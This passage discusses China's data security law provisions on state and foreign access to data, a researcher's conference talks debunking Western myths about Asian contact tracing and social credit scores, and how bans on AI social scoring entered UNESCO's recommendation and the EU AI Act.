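Article 32 of the draft required organisations to cooperate when the authorities needed data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The authorities had to go through "strict approval procedures". DigiChina's translation refers to "public security departments and national departments". The second phrase is probably a slip, because the Chinese names the state security organs, which include China's main civilian intelligence service. The translation also has the authorities "consult" data, a rather mild rendering of *diaoqu*, which is closer to "obtain". DigiChina's analysis, published within about a week, named the Ministry of State Security as one of the agencies concerned, so anyone who read both would have understood that Article 32 covered the state security organs.

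China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work and sets no clear limits on what that may involve. The analysts thought an approval procedure might at least narrow such demands, but this depended on what the procedure was, whether a company could contest a request, and whether security agencies would follow written rules at all.

The 2021 law kept the article almost unchanged and resolved none of these questions. Cory calls China's system of state access to data the world's "least constrained", citing the lack of independent courts and of any duty to disclose requests. However, he argues in his testimony for a tougher American trade policy and doesn't compare China with every other government. Still, the law doesn't describe the approval procedure or give companies a way to challenge a request.

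Foreign authorities face a much stricter rule. Under the draft's Article 33, anyone who received a foreign law enforcement request for data stored in mainland China had to report it and get permission before handing anything over, subject to any relevant treaty. The draft set no specific fine for ignoring this. Legislators later added one, Borak reported in *China to punish data exports to overseas courts*. The final law sets fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases and extends the rule to foreign courts.

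The ban covers all data stored in the mainland, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada described the penalties as applying to transfers of important data. If an American court orders a bank to produce emails from its Shanghai office, the bank may have to choose between defying the court and breaking Chinese law. Borak also notes that the rule can shield Chinese companies from foreign pressure by giving them a legal reason to refuse. France has long had a similar law that restricts handing commercial documents to foreign courts.

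### Retaliation against foreign restrictions

Article 24 of the draft would allow China to take "corresponding measures" against any country that discriminated against it in trade or investment involving data or technology. DigiChina's analysts linked this to American policy. The US government had begun to review foreign investments that gave the buyer access to sensitive data about Americans, and it reportedly wanted to restrict TikTok and the drone maker DJI. Article 24 would give Chinese officials an explicit legal basis for responding in kind.

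Chinese officials don't necessarily need the retaliation article, which would require them to name the foreign measure they object to. A security review lets them retaliate without saying so. In March 2023 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American chipmaker, and two months later it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Many observers took this as a response to American restrictions on chip exports to China, but the CAC cited security risks and never published the facts behind them.

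## Public talks on how the West describes technology in Asia

On 27 December 2019, Tai gave a 90-minute talk about the Hong Kong protests at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly gathering of hackers and activists that the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) organises in Germany. They had covered the protests as a reporter for seven months. According to the programme entry, CCC's *What the World can learn from Hongkong* (2019), international reporting had unfairly simplified the movement, and the talk drew on anonymous interviews with protesters. Tai told the audience that they were a doctoral student at MIT, so they had begun the doctorate by 2019, earlier than their 2022 re:publica biography shows.

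Much of the talk explained how protesters avoided arrest. Their motto, "be water", came from the martial artist Bruce Lee and meant gathering suddenly and dispersing before the police could surround them. Anyone who saw a police unit could report it to a bot on the messaging app Telegram. A public channel posted the reports, and volunteers turned them into live maps. One protester, heading home in a black shirt that marked them as a protester, asked friends for help and within minutes received a screenshot with a route around every unit on the map. Tai acknowledged that nobody could say how many arrests the maps had prevented. *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), based on interviews with 11 protesters, also found that they favoured Telegram and used it to organise street action.

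Tai spoke about Hong Kong again at re:publica in 2022, in a conversation with Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator in exile. The conference programme described it as a discussion of how to fight authoritarianism.

### Contact tracing

Because of the pandemic, the Congress of 2021 took place online under the name rC3. Tai's talk on 29 December, CCC's *Painting Tech Dystopia* (2021), was a recording followed by live questions. Its subtitle was "How the West tells itself fairytales about Asia - and believes they are real". Tai spent most of the talk on why Westerners believe such stories and what harm follows. Rather than refute the stories in detail, Tai showed slides listing people who had already done so.

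The first example was contact tracing. Tai said the *New York Times* twice reported in April 2020 that Asian countries had invested heavily in digital contact tracing. Many people in Germany imagined that governments in Asia tracked everyone around the clock and automatically warned anyone who had met an infected person. Tai, who was in Germany at the time, wanted to write an article about these apps but couldn't find any that worked like that. A technology journalist at *The Economist* also objected that Asian countries relied on human tracers like everyone else. By late 2021, according to Tai, Germans were repeating the claim about digital tracing as fact.

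The story had some basis in fact. When Tai travelled to Taiwan in November 2020, they had to spend two weeks in quarantine, and the government used their phone's location to check that they stayed there. People retelling the story described this temporary check on new arrivals as permanent surveillance of everyone in Asia.

Tai's account fits the spring of 2020 better than the following year. Even in early 2020, South Korean investigators could use phone and bank card records to reconstruct a patient's movements, though only after a positive test. By mid-2021 most people in Singapore had the app or token of TraceTogether, a government scheme that logged nearby devices by Bluetooth. Tai partly allowed for this, saying they had found no such system working at scale until very recently. During the questions, they also described a Chinese system, begun that autumn, in which the authorities used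 phone locations to identify people who had been near an infected person. It flagged so many people that users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, mocked it in songs and poems.

### The supposed citizen score

Tai's other example was the belief that the Chinese government gives every citizen a trustworthiness score. They showed an illustration from *Wired* of people with three-digit numbers above their heads, and quoted a 2018 German newspaper article in which cameras and drones award points for helping a neighbour and deduct them for running a red light.

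The social credit system is a loose set of blacklists, records and local pilot schemes. A court blacklist stops people who ignore judgments from buying plane tickets. Some cities gave residents points, but when the *South China Morning Post* visited one, it found people filling in paper forms and residents who didn't know they had a score. Tai compared Western accounts to science fiction because writers had taken a vague government document and imagined the rest.

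Other research from the time supports this. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) found no unified national score in China's social credit system, and no use of AI or facial recognition in the data the system evaluated. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, called it the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring schemes. MERICS also warned that officials could use "credit" as an arbitrary label and impose disproportionate punishments.

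The three-digit number may come from Sesame Credit, a private rating from 350 to 950 run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Tai recommended asking Chinese friends whether they have a score, but the answers could be misleading. Some would say yes and mean Sesame Credit, while others might live in a pilot city and say no because they had never heard of their score. Tai also warned that people don't always understand the systems they live under.

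Tai took most of their advice on reading such stories from Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied social credit in China. One warning sign is a single anecdote that is repeatedly retold with small changes, such as the story that a university rejected a student because of social credit, supposedly a real case. In a country of China's size, a real policy would produce many cases. Another warning sign is an article that cites only other English-language articles, since several newspapers can repeat one mistake and appear to confirm it. DigiChina's translations help, but Tai added that even an accurate translation needs someone to explain its political context. Tai also advised readers to look for reporting from the place itself and not to assume that a local experiment will spread to the whole country.

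An audience member pointed out that none of Tai's five sources on social credit were peer-reviewed. Tai replied that several authors had done fieldwork and that academic publishing is slow. Tai also suggested that scholars have little reason to study a system that has little effect on people's lives.

Later peer-reviewed research largely supports Tai's account. By 2026 scholars described a fragmented and often dysfunctional programme that affects businesses more than individuals. Chinese state media still treated a unified system as a plan. In April 2025 an expert quoted in state media proposed connecting separate platforms so that people could see their records on a single "dashboard" (Global Times, 2025). Such a system would be more integrated than the one Tai described, but it would not necessarily give each person a single score.

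### The harm in the stories

Tai gave five reasons why the myths matter. The first was techno-Orientalism, the portrayal of Asia as an alien, futuristic and usually threatening world of technology. The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins used the term in the 1990s for Western anxieties about Japan, building on Edward Said's criticism of how Europeans had depicted the Middle East. Tai considered such portrayals racist because they do not show people in Asia as ordinary human beings.

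The stories also damage trust in Western media. Tai knew Chinese people who had moved to Germany, read obvious falsehoods about China and concluded that German newspapers, like Chinese ones, served a hidden agenda. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible.

Exotic portrayals also make it harder for countries to learn from one another. Tai had reported on Taiwan's response to the pandemic and thought that other governments could adopt parts of it, but people who see Asia as a dystopia are unlikely to look there for ideas. Such portrayals also make it harder to learn from failures. Tai's example was emotion recognition, software that is supposed to infer feelings from faces or voices. Tai praised a report on the Chinese market by Vidushi Marda and Ahmed for Article 19, a London organisation that defends free expression. It described companies that exaggerated what their products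 could do, and private and government buyers who believed them. Tai concluded that officials anywhere may buy AI that doesn't work, because the seller profits from overstating its abilities. A reader looking for dystopia would miss this lesson and conclude that the Chinese state can read minds.

Western companies can use the image of China to defend themselves. According to Tai, Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that regulating American technology companies would help their Chinese rivals. Tai thought this allowed Facebook to excuse its own faults by pointing to something worse. But more accurate reporting would weaken this defence only a little, because Facebook could point to China's real censorship just as well as to myths about it.

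Finally, critics of the Chinese government may help its propaganda by making it look stronger than it is. Asked whether Beijing spreads such myths deliberately, Tai knew of no specific campaign. They cited research by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, who found that propaganda can discourage opposition without persuading anyone, by demonstrating the state's power. Huang studied people in China, so his research doesn't show that foreign newspaper articles have the same effect. Chinese state media do advertise the system's reach, however. The expert in Global Times said the system was ready to serve two or even three billion people, more than China's population.

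Tai did not deny that there is surveillance in China, and recommended two books as examples of how to write about real abuses in detail: Darren Byler's *In the Camps*, on the technology used against Muslims in Xinjiang, and Margaret Roberts's *Censored*, a quantitative study of online censorship.

### The ban on AI social scoring

The remaining harm was that campaigners and politicians spend limited energy on imaginary problems. Tai's example was the ban on social scoring in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which member states, including China, had adopted on 23 November, five weeks before the talk. Tai had a strong hunch that the ban was included because people had heard of a Chinese system that didn't exist as they imagined it, but acknowledged that it might have another origin. Trivium China's *Isn’t it AIronic* (2021) noted that English-language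 media scoffed at China's support for the ban. *Politico* reported that China had helped popularise social scoring.

UNESCO's guidelines state that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" but don't name any country. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on them, didn't name one either when she explained the ban, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

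The drafting history is more helpful, because the clause was added late. In its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from September of that year, UNESCO had no ban in the paragraph that now contains it. It asked only that AI methods be proportionate, respect the document's values and rest on sound science, and that humans make the final decision in matters of life and death. At the end of April 2021, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital still quoted the old wording on life and death in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). The ban appears in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which negotiators approved on 25 June, and Global Partners Digital welcomed it as an addition in August.

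Negotiators therefore probably added the ban in the spring of 2021. On 21 April, five days before their first session, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which also banned social scoring. Global Partners Digital observed that the new language brought UNESCO into line with the European effort. The Commission's proposal is a likely model, although no document confirms this or identifies the government that suggested the clause.

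Tai's hunch about where the idea came from may well be right, even if it reached UNESCO through the EU, since ideas about China probably influenced the European ban as well. In *China's social credit score*, the MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee quotes lurid claims about Chinese social credit from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that a low score leads to re-education.

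The claim that the ban diverted energy from real problems has less support. The same sentence prohibits mass surveillance, which is the sort of issue Tai wanted people to work on. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records more than 300 amendments and over 40 hours of consultations between the two sessions. It describes disagreements about privacy, gender and the protection of whistle-blowers but doesn't mention social scoring, so diplomats seem to have spent very little time on it. Negotiators also wrote into the text, at Russia's request, that the recommendation is voluntary.

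A ban inspired by a misunderstanding can still be useful if it covers practices that exist outside China. The European proposal applied to public authorities that used AI to rate people's trustworthiness and then treated them unfairly or penalised them in an unrelated area of life. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) concluded that many scoring practices fit this description. The final law also covers private companies. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it prohibits certain kinds of scoring based on social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics that the software has inferred or predicted. A European landlord could break this rule by using AI to reject tenants because of their social media posts.

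The EU also acted on emotion recognition, despite the attention to social scoring. The 2021 proposal mostly required users of such software to tell people about it, but the final act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
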